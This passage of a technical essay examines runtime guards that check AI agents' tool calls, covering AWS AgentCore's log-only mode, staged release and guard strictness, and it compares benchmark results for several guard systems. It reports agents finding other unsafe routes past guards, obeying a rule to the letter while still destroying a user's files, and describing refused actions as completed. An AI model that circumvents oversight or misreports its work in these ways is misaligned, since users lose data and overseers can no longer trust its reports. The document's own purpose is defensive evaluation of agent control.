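AWS has added a log-only mode to Policy, its commercial service for controlling agents. AWS previewed the service in December 2025 (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more*, 2025) and fully released it in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). The service checks each tool call outside the agent's own code. Users can describe a policy in ordinary language, and the service translates it into Cedar.

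AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains how to test one policy without enforcing it while the others remain in force. The service separately counts the requests that the policy matched and those where it would have changed the decision. A developer can then make the policy active, and return it to log-only mode if it causes problems.

The second count is more useful. A trial rule against deleting folders may match 40 requests, but if an active rule already blocks 38 of them, enforcing the trial rule would change only two decisions. AWS says a sustained count of zero means the policy will not block current traffic. It could also mean the policy does nothing, so a developer still needs to test it on known harmful actions.

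New policies are active by default, so a system that learns rules automatically would have to request log-only mode for each one. The log can also be incomplete. The service reports when it could not fully evaluate the trial policies, and a developer should check for this before relying on a count of zero in the log.

AWS recommends days or weeks of observation when choosing a threshold for a guard that scores content. For the guard in the cost example, one day would reveal about 50 false blocks. Measuring missed violations would take much longer, because only one harmful action occurs each day. The guard would have to catch 29 out of 29 harmful actions to show that it misses fewer than 10%, which would take about a month. Someone would also have to find the harmful actions independently, since the guard's log doesn't identify the ones it misses.

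Log-only mode lets all those harmful actions go ahead. Over 29 days, the company would suffer about 1.3 million in harm that the guard would have prevented. A short trial is therefore good for measuring false blocks, but a long one can be very expensive when the danger is real. Like replay, the log can't show how the agent would respond to a block.

### The CrowdStrike update

A failed update to CrowdStrike's security software in July 2024 shows why automatic validation is not enough. The software, Falcon, monitors computers for signs of attack. CrowdStrike regularly sends it new detection rules as configuration data, separate from the program's code.

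CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a type of rule whose definition listed 21 inputs, although Falcon supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm at first because the early rules accepted any value for input 21. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released a rule that required a particular value for that input. Falcon tried to read the missing input, and Windows crashed.

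An automatic validator had checked the new rule, but the validator was also written for 21 inputs. Earlier tests had missed the problem too, because all 12 fixed cases in the automated suite accepted any value for the last input.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says that the company released the rule based on the March tests, its trust in the validator and earlier successful releases. There had been four such releases, but they were not a fair sample because none of them had used input 21. Even in a fair sample, four successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%.

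CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports that by then it had affected about 8.5 million Windows devices, by Microsoft's count, and disrupted hospitals and airlines. Ten days after the release, CrowdStrike said about 99% of its Windows sensors were online, compared with before the update. Withdrawing the rule protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had crashed.

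The company already released new versions of the Falcon program in stages, first to its own computers and then to those of early adopters, but it had no such process for detection rules. After the incident, it began releasing rules in stages too, with a monitoring period before each expansion, and gave customers more control over when they receive them. It also began testing every new rule in the component that interprets it, and made the validator compare a rule's inputs with those supplied.

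A developer may likewise treat an agent's learned rule as data and release it without the tests that a code change would receive. A validator may also make the same false assumption as the rule. For example, both may assume that a folder's files are always stored inside it, but a Windows junction points to a folder stored elsewhere. Even a rule in log-only mode can cause a failure, because the software still has to run it. CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed computers, although it was meant only to collect information about possible attacks.

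The comparison has limits. Falcon runs in the Windows kernel, where an error can crash the whole computer. A guard for an agent usually runs as an ordinary program, so a crash would more likely stop the agent or leave its actions unchecked. CrowdStrike's engineers also wrote the faulty rule, and the immediate cause was a memory error rather than a poor choice of what to block.

Staged release is particularly good at catching frequent, obvious failures. In the cost example, a first stage with 1% of the work would cover 100 actions a day. Over a week, the guard would probably make three or four false blocks, but the chance of even one harmful action appearing would be only about 7%. The first stage would therefore limit the harm from false blocks but provide little evidence about missed violations.

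CrowdStrike's account is strong evidence that these weaknesses can combine to cause a serious failure, but it doesn't measure how many failures staged release would prevent. Omran and colleagues don't report a measured effect of Agent Gym's approvals, and AWS gives no outcome data for log-only mode. None of the three sources makes a controlled comparison between rules that went through these safeguards and similar rules that didn't.

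### Choosing what happens when a rule fires

When a rule applies, a guard can ask the user before the agent continues, as in AgentSpec, for example, instead of always stopping the agent.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the choice with a request to send $100 to Bob. If Bob is the user's son, the transfer is routine, but the agent might choose a different Bob. Their rule requires the user to confirm any transfer to someone who is not a verified family member. A complete ban would stop many legitimate payments, while a warning to the model might not prevent a mistaken transfer.

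Asking a person to approve actions is often a sensible starting point for a high-impact rule whose accuracy is uncertain. The guard in the cost example would ask about 51 actions a day. At 5 in staff time each, these questions would cost about 255 a day, even when blocking the same actions would cost 100,000. If the reviewer wrongly approved half of the harmful actions the guard caught, asking would still prevent 22,500 of harm a day. Unlike log-only mode, asking would prevent harm while the developer was still learning how well the rule worked.

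But only about one question in 57 would concern a harmful action, so approval fatigue is a risk. Asking is also impractical if the agent works overnight or has to act within seconds.

In those cases, a reversible fallback may be better. For example, the guard could move a folder to a holding area for 30 days instead of deleting it. A false block would then waste some disk space, and the user could still recover the photographs. The fallback also needs testing, because moving a folder can break a program that expects it in its old location.

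Warnings suit rules whose violations are easy to repair. In Elkoussy and Perez's experiments, warnings raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's average compliance score from 0.60 to 0.87, whereas ending the run after repeated violations lowered it to 0.53. These were artificial tasks with arithmetic tools, where a violation did no lasting damage. Elkoussy and Perez say the right choice among blocking, warning, rolling back and involving a person depends on the use case.

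A developer can change how the guard responds to flagged deletions as evidence accumulates. If users reject nearly all of these deletions, and a check of the few they approved finds no legitimate need for them, the guard can start blocking such deletions automatically. If users approve nearly all of them, the developer may want to add an exception. Because that would loosen the rule, someone other than the users who approved the deletions should first check a sample of the deleted folders against their backups.

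## What stricter thresholds do to task performance

Wu and colleagues advise tightening thresholds for high-stakes use. A developer can tighten at least three settings, but tightening one of them affects blocking in the opposite direction from tightening the other two.

| Setting | A stricter choice for the deletion rule | Effect on blocking |
|---|---|---|
| How good a candidate rule must be before it is enforced | Accept it only if it blocks at most 5% of effective actions in replay, instead of 15% | Less, because fewer rules pass |
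| How readily an enforced rule fires | Block deletions of more than 10 files, instead of more than 100 | More |
| How many rules apply at once | Enforce 20 rules together, instead of 5 | More |

### Stricter acceptance

Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of MetaAct's replay gate by removing it. Without the gate, every candidate that compiled went into use on ScienceWorld. The first two rows of the table come from replay and the last two from live episodes.

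| | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of failed runs | 0.211 | 0.433 |
| Harmful blocking | 0 | 0.069 |
| Violation rate | 0.167 | 0.229 |
| Average task score | 50.77 | 48.36 |

Removing the gate doubled coverage, but the agents violated more rules and scored lower. Some of the extra coverage evidently came from blocking correct actions.

The replay figures are more reliable than the live ones. The violation rates are consistent with 8 and 11 cases out of 48, a difference of three. The scores are averages over three repeats of 60 episodes, and the paper doesn't report how much they varied. In a separate comparison on ScienceWorld, the gap between learned and hand-written guards ranged from +6.8 to −3.4 points over three repeats, so a difference of 2.4 points could easily be due to chance.

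In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues showed which of the gate's limits matter by changing only the acceptance test for a fixed pool of ScienceWorld candidates. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages, which fit a pool of 70 candidates for 23 task types.

| Acceptance test | Candidates accepted | Task types with a rule | Task types with a harmful rule |
|---|---|---|---|
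| Full gate | 45 | 16 | 3 (18.8%) |
| No coverage limit | 58 | 20 | 3 (15.0%) |
| No limit on blocked effective actions | 49 | 19 | 6 (31.6%) |
| No gate | 70 | 23 | 6 (26.1%) |

Removing the limit on blocked effective actions let three more task types receive a rule, but the number with a harmful rule also rose by three. The average false-block rate fell slightly, from 2.5% to 2.1%, so a developer who watched only that average would have missed the increase in harmful rules. Two task types received a rule that the paper classes as catastrophic, but only in the version with no gate.

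Dropping the coverage limit added rules for four task types without adding any harmful ones. This doesn't show that the extra rules were useful. A rule below the limit catches fewer than 30% of the recorded failures, and its main danger is that people will think it protects them. In a larger pool of 112 candidates from five learning runs, lowering the coverage limit to zero did not give a rule to any task type that lacked one, but removing both limits on false blocks raised the number of accepted candidates from 57 to 73.

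A developer who finds the gate too strict should therefore loosen the coverage limit before the limits on false blocks, especially for a rule against a rare but disastrous action. Such a rule may be worth having even if it catches only one kind of failure.

Strict acceptance also leaves many task types without any learned rule. In the three-repeat comparison, MetaAct enforced rules for 10 of 30 ScienceWorld task types and none for the other 20. On those 20, its agents scored 3.7 points higher than agents with hand-written guards, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 11 points lower to 19 points higher. The results show no sign that going without a learned rule hurt the agents, but the experiment was too small to exclude that possibility.

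### Rules that fire more readily

A small false-block rate per action can affect a large share of tasks, because a long task gives the guard many chances to make a mistake. If errors are independent and the guard wrongly blocks a share f of correct actions, the chance of at least one false block in n correct actions is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| False-block rate per action | 10 actions | 30 actions | 100 actions |
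|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 14% | 39% |
| 2% | 18% | 45% | 87% |

If errors were independent, a rule that just met MetaAct's 15% limit on falsely blocking effective actions would interrupt more than 99% of runs with 30 such actions. Real errors tend to cluster, so false blocks affect fewer tasks than this but do more damage to each one.

A false block does not always ruin the task. If the agent recovers from a share r of them, the chance that at least one stops the task is

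1 − (1 − f(1 − r))ⁿ

If a rule wrongly blocks 2% of actions and a task takes 30 actions, an agent that recovers from nine in ten false blocks fails about 6% of tasks because of them, compared with about 26% for an agent that recovers from half. Improving recovery can therefore help as much as making the rule more accurate.

There is little direct evidence comparing the same rule at different levels of strictness. In the AGENT-RISK experiment, the stricter of two guards intervened in more runs and let fewer runs end in harm. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) provides a more detailed comparison, using agents that carry out a project while the user asks for steps out of order, cancels some and repeats others. A program outside the model records which steps are finished, cancelled or waiting for another step, and a guard blocks any action that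 conflicts with this record.

In a test with real software tools, an agent using the small model Qwen3.6-35B completed 88% of projects without a mistake under this guard. Many of the remaining errors occurred when the user asked for a step that was not yet possible, and the agent carried out the missing earlier steps before doing the one requested. The guard allowed every action because each was possible when the agent took it, but the user had not asked for the earlier steps. A stricter guard that also refused any step other than the one requested raised the success rate to 96%.

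A stricter guard lowered the agent's score on PM-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent has to recognise from ordinary text when it is time to act. With the same model, the agent scored 0.63 with no guard and 0.66 with a guard that used only the record. When the guard also enforced a language model's judgement about whether an action was due, the score fell to 0.55. That guard refused about 22 choices per run, 17 of which were correct.

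The stricter guard relied on a language model's judgement in both tests. Recognising a vague cue is harder than working out which step a user has asked for, which is usually easy. The PM-Bench result comes from a single simulated week, so its exact size is uncertain.

### More rules at once

False blocks also add up across rules. Suppose each rule wrongly blocks 0.5% of correct actions, and these mistakes are independent. In a task of 30 correct actions, the chance of at least one false block is 14% with one rule and 78% with ten, because ten rules make 300 checks.

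To keep that chance at 10%, each rule could wrongly block only about 0.035% of actions. By the earlier calculation for clean test runs, showing that a single rule stays within this rate would take about 8,500 independent actions with no false blocks. Most developers won't have that many, so they need to limit the number of rules or the range of actions each one covers.

MetaAct's block rate rose from 35% to 51% when Zhao and colleagues combined rules that overlapped in scope. Even sets of about 33 rules compiled without errors, so a format check would not have revealed the increase. Both percentages include correct blocks, such as those that stop an agent from repeating a useless action, and the paper doesn't report how task scores changed.

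Adding rules can also help. When the researchers stopped MetaAct from combining old and new rule sets, the average ScienceWorld score fell from 50.8 to 47.4 and the violation rate rose from 0.167 to 0.292. MetaAct tests the combined set before using it, whereas a developer who approves rules one at a time may never see how they work together. Each new rule should therefore be tested in replay together with the rules already in force.

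### When a guard raises or lowers success

Suppose success means completing a task without breaking the policy. A guard gains tasks when it stops a violation and the agent then finishes properly. It loses tasks when it blocks correct work that the agent can't complete another way. The change in the success rate is roughly

vs − ub

Here v is the share of runs with a violation that the guard would stop, and s is the share of those runs that the agent then completes properly. The variable u is the share of runs that would have succeeded without the guard, and b is the share of those that fail because of false blocks.

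Suppose a guard turns 40% of runs with violations into successes (s) and causes 5% of runs that would have succeeded to fail (b). If 60% of an agent's runs contain violations and 30% would succeed without the guard, the guard raises the success rate by 22.5 percentage points. If only 3.5% contain violations and 80% would succeed without it, the same guard lowers the success rate by 2.6 points. Published results vary widely for the same reasons: the accuracy of the rules, the number of violations to stop, and what the agent does after a block.

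### The accuracy of the rules

MetaAct's benchmark results include two other systems that block actions. AgentSpec used rules written by a language model, and OntoGuard used rules drawn from task demonstrations. Act-only and ReAct are simple agents without guards, and ReAct writes out its reasoning before acting. TextCraft is a text game about crafting objects.

| | ALFWorld success | ScienceWorld score | TextCraft success | WebShop score |
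|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act-only | 79.9% | 44.3 | 61.7% | 57.6 |
| ReAct | 85.1% | 27.5 | 66.7% | 21.7 |
| AgentSpec | 33.6% | 37.4 | 23.3% | 0.0 |
| OntoGuard | 29.9% | 34.1 | 78.3% | 9.3 |
| MetaAct | 95.5% | 62.1 | 95.0% | 62.1 |

OntoGuard did even worse than AgentSpec on ALFWorld but beat both simple agents on TextCraft, so the same method of producing rules can improve performance in one environment and greatly reduce it in another.

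The table is weaker evidence for MetaAct's own guards. MetaAct accepted no rules on ALFWorld, because the agent rarely failed there, so some other part of the system must account for its 95.5%. Its 62.1 on ScienceWorld appears to come from the repeat in which MetaAct did best against the hand-written guards. The full system averaged 50.8 in the gate experiment, below the 54.6 that AutoGen, a framework for coordinating several agents, scored without a guard in the main comparison.

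AgentSpec's results in other studies suggest that the rules matter more than the software that enforces them. The next table compares success with and without AgentSpec. For the customer-service tasks, success means completing the task without breaking the policy.

| Study | Task and model | No guard | AgentSpec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamath and colleagues | Retail, Qwen3-32B | 25.5% | 37.4% |
| Kamath and colleagues | Airline, Qwen3-32B | 17.3% | 38.7% |
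| He and colleagues | Airline, GPT-5.4-mini | 34.0% | 50.0% |
| He and colleagues | Retail, Claude Opus 4.6 | 46.5% | 37.7% |
| Zhao and colleagues | ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4-flash | 85.1% (ReAct) | 33.6% |

Kamath and colleagues translated a written policy into AgentSpec's language, and AgentSpec raised success in both kinds of work. On the airline tasks, it did slightly better than their own system, Agent-C, which reached 35.8%. The worst result came from rules written by a language model, but the models and tasks also differed, among other things. In every row, the researchers were testing a competitor to their own system.

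A guard that relies on a language model's judgments can perform poorly on both safety and task completion. Kamath and colleagues tested DynaGuard, in which a second model checks each action against the policy. With Qwen3-32B on the retail tasks, the share of runs that obeyed the policy rose from 37.7% to 77.1%, but the share that both obeyed it and completed the task fell from 25.5% to 9.6%.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of accuracy more directly by adding errors to their guard's record, such as marking an unfinished step as done. In their main test, an episode counts as a success only if the agent handles every request correctly. With the original record, 98% of episodes succeeded. The success rate fell to 72% with an average of 0.8 errors per episode, to 41% with 1.9, and to 6% with 6.5.

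Less obvious errors also reduced task success. The guard uses a model to identify which step each request refers to, and this worked almost perfectly on the test's standard wording. When another model rephrased the requests, the guard misidentified the step for about 2.4% of them. If errors were independent, that rate would produce at least one error in about two thirds of 44-turn episodes. The success rate with the guard fell from 100% to 78% on the rephrased requests, while agents that received only text showed no significant change.

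### How common the violations are

Agent-C shows this effect most clearly because Kamath and colleagues tested weak and strong models with the same policies. Success again means completing the task without violating the policy.

| Model and task | Runs with a violation, no guard | Success, no guard | Success, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 62.3% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 64.7% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
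| GPT-5, airline | 28.7% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 30.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 8.1% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 7.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |

Agent-C roughly doubled Qwen3-32B's success rate but added less than five percentage points for the stronger models. Part of the gain comes from the paper's definition of success, which counts a run as a failure if it completes the task but breaks the policy. If violations were ignored, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a guard could have completed up to 83.5% of the retail tasks. Agent-C may therefore have slightly reduced the number of customers who got what they asked for, even though the measured success rate rose.

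SEVerA's results on τ²-bench, a newer version of the same benchmark, show why comparing a guarded agent with an unguarded one can mislead. Banerjee and colleagues used the small model Qwen3-8B and counted every resolved request, even if the agent had broken the policy.

| | Retail: resolved | Retail: violations | Airline: resolved | Airline: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 11.3% | 76.3% | 13.2% | 68.4% |
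| Agent-C | 42.2% | 0% | 39.4% | 0% |
| SEVerA without constraints | 49.4% | 10.3% | 44.7% | 25.5% |
| SEVerA | 53.6% | 0% | 52.6% | 0% |

Most of the improvement over the model alone came from SEVerA's search for a better agent program, which worked well even without constraints. Adding the constraints removed the remaining violations and raised completion by 4 percentage points on retail and 8 on airline. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 97 retail tasks and 38 airline tasks, so the gains amount to about four retail tasks and three airline tasks. This is good evidence that the constraints did not greatly harm performance, but only weak evidence that they improved it.

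Banerjee and colleagues also say that SEVerA with Qwen3-8B beats Agent-C with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on airline tasks, by 52.6% to 47.3%. Kamath and colleagues report 43.5% for Agent-C with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they used the older benchmark, so the two systems have not been compared like for like with these models.

Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern when they turned τ²-bench's airline policy into a guard. The guard raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39% to 54% but did not change Qwen3.6-35B's, because only 3.5% of the smaller model's runs contained a mistake the guard could catch. Most of the larger model's gain did not depend on blocking, since showing that model the relevant record as text raised its success rate to 52%.

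A guard helps less when the model reasons better. In the ten-step project test, Qwen3-235B succeeded in 38% of episodes from the conversation alone and 98% with the guard. When it could reason before each reply, it succeeded in 80% without the guard and 95% with it. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a stronger model, succeeded in all 32 of its episodes without a guard when it could reason and the instructions clearly stated that each step should happen only once.

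A guard that helped an older model may therefore lower a newer model's success rate, because it still wrongly blocks some actions even though the failures it was built to catch have become rare. Developers should repeat the comparison when they change models. A high-impact rule may be worth keeping even if it lowers the success rate, since preventing one disaster can matter more than losing a few tasks.

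### What the agent does after a block

An agent that receives only a refusal may repeat the action, give up or try something worse. In a ScienceWorld test with GPT-4.1-mini, Zhao and colleagues found that telling the agent which rule it had broken, without blocking the action, raised the average score by 5.7 points. Doing both raised it by 8.6 points, the largest gain of any version they tried.

How an agent recovers from a rejected call also affects how many tasks it completes. Agent-C can either go back to where the call began or send the whole prompt again. With the same rules and the same model, Qwen3-8B, both methods achieved full compliance, but going back gave a higher success rate on the retail tasks (42.1% against 36.5%) and the airline tasks (39.3% against 36.7%). Going back also wasted far less output, with an average of 18 tokens rejected per run on the retail tasks, compared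 with 257 when Agent-C sent the prompt again.

Soteria gives the agent more help, because when the guard blocks a step, a plan shows which steps remain. He et al. tested it on 207 tasks: 50 airline, 114 retail, and 43 longer tasks from the Toolathlon benchmark that involve files and documents. Each cell in the table shows the share of tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 completed, followed by the share it completed without a violation.

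| | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 64.0% / 52.0% | 53.5% / 46.5% | 30.2% / 11.6% |
| AgentSpec | 62.0% / 56.0% | 44.7% / 37.7% | 27.9% / 9.3% |
| Soteria | 88.0% / 88.0% | 90.4% / 90.4% | 18.6% / 18.6% |

On the retail tasks, AgentSpec and two other guards without a plan all reduced completion, to between 35% and 45%, while Soteria raised it to 90%. Some of this gain probably came from the plan itself, because a plan guides an agent even when nothing is blocked. A smaller experiment on the airline tasks isolates the effect of blocking. He and colleagues added Soteria's guard to agents that already had a verified plan, and completion rose from 54% to 60% with GPT-5.4-mini and stayed at 62% with Gemini 3 Flash. The rise could be due to chance, since there were only 50 tasks, but there is no sign that blocking lowered completion.

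The drop in task completion is clearer on Toolathlon, where Opus completed 13 of the 43 tasks without a guard but only 8 with Soteria. Only 5 of the 13 were free of violations, compared with all 8 under Soteria. The choice between them depends on whether someone cares only about finished work or has to answer for the violations.

Recovery also takes money and computing time. Soteria averaged $0.80 per airline task with Opus, compared with $0.32 without a guard, because it writes a new plan each time the customer replies. On Toolathlon, which needs only one plan per task, Soteria was cheaper than the unguarded agent. MetaAct's agents used about 85,000 tokens per ScienceWorld episode, compared with 22,000 for the Act-only agent. Much of the difference probably came from replanning after a block and from continuing runs that would otherwise have ended early.

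When an agent never finds an acceptable action, SEVerA uses its verified fallback, which produced the final output in 15.6% of retail tasks and 21.6% of airline tasks. The fallback keeps the agent within the policy but usually leaves the customer's problem unsolved. An agent that used only the fallback would have completed about 5% of the tasks in either set.

The user also needs to know when an action did not happen. In Zhang and colleagues' project test, the guard originally reported a refusal to the agent only on the next turn. With Qwen3.6-35B, the agent's replies described 70 of 86 refused actions as completed. When the guard reported refusals immediately, the replies described none of the 89 refused actions that way. The success rate did not change, so a developer who checked only that rate would have missed the false reports.

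### Safe actions and safe tasks

A guard checks actions, but users care about the result of the whole task. Dantas and colleagues use the safe success rate for this purpose:

safe success rate = (tasks completed correctly with no violation) / (all tasks)

An agent that refuses to do anything has no violations and a safe success rate of zero.

In their review, Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer-service agents in which guards blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes after being blocked. The reviewers call this effect the "verifier tax". They warn that the finding comes from one study, which they rate at moderate risk of bias, and that other researchers need to repeat it.

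An agent that keeps trying can get past a guard that stops most unsafe actions. If the guard misses 6% of unsafe actions and the agent tries ten different ones, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or 46%, assuming the misses are independent. Each block protects the user only if the agent then changes its goal or finds a safe way to reach it.

Data from He and colleagues contain a similar result, although they did not set out to test this. With GPT-5.4-mini on Toolathlon, AgentSpec raised the share of runs without a violation from 42% to 93%, but the number of tasks completed without a violation fell from one of 43 to zero. The unguarded agent completed only five of the tasks, with or without a violation, so the result is better evidence of how misleading a high compliance rate can be than of how much AgentSpec harmed performance.

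A task can go wrong even when the guard makes no mistake. For example, an agent can follow every rule about when cancellations are allowed and still cancel the wrong passenger's flight. In Zhang and colleagues' airline test, the guard blocked every booking change that broke the policy, but 35% of Qwen3-235B's runs still contained a wrongful change, down from 54% without the guard.

Guards of this kind also can't make an agent do something it has left out. Most of the remaining failures in the project test were requests that the agent should have carried out but did not. There were 68 such omissions across ten sets of episodes with Qwen3-235B. The guard caused 35 of them by wrongly treating a step as blocked. In another 17, the agent declined despite a go-ahead from the guard, and in the other 16 it tried but entered the wrong code or order number.

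The deletion rule could fail in the same ways. Suppose a user asks an agent to free disk space by moving old photographs to an external drive. The agent copies half of them before the drive fills up, then tries to delete the original folder, and the guard blocks the deletion. If the agent stops there, the photographs are safe but the disk is still full. The agent could instead move the remaining photographs to a temporary folder that the computer clears at the next restart, then delete the empty original folder. It would obey the rule at every step, and the user would still lose those photographs.

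A developer choosing a threshold needs to run complete tasks in a sandbox at each candidate setting and check the final state of the files as well as the guard's log. Counting unfinished tasks separately from harmful ones helps the developer decide what to change. If a stricter setting leaves more tasks unfinished, the agent may need a narrower rule or better advice after the guard blocks an action. If harm continues while the number of blocks rises, the agent is probably getting around the rule, and lowering the rule's threshold is unlikely to stop the harm.
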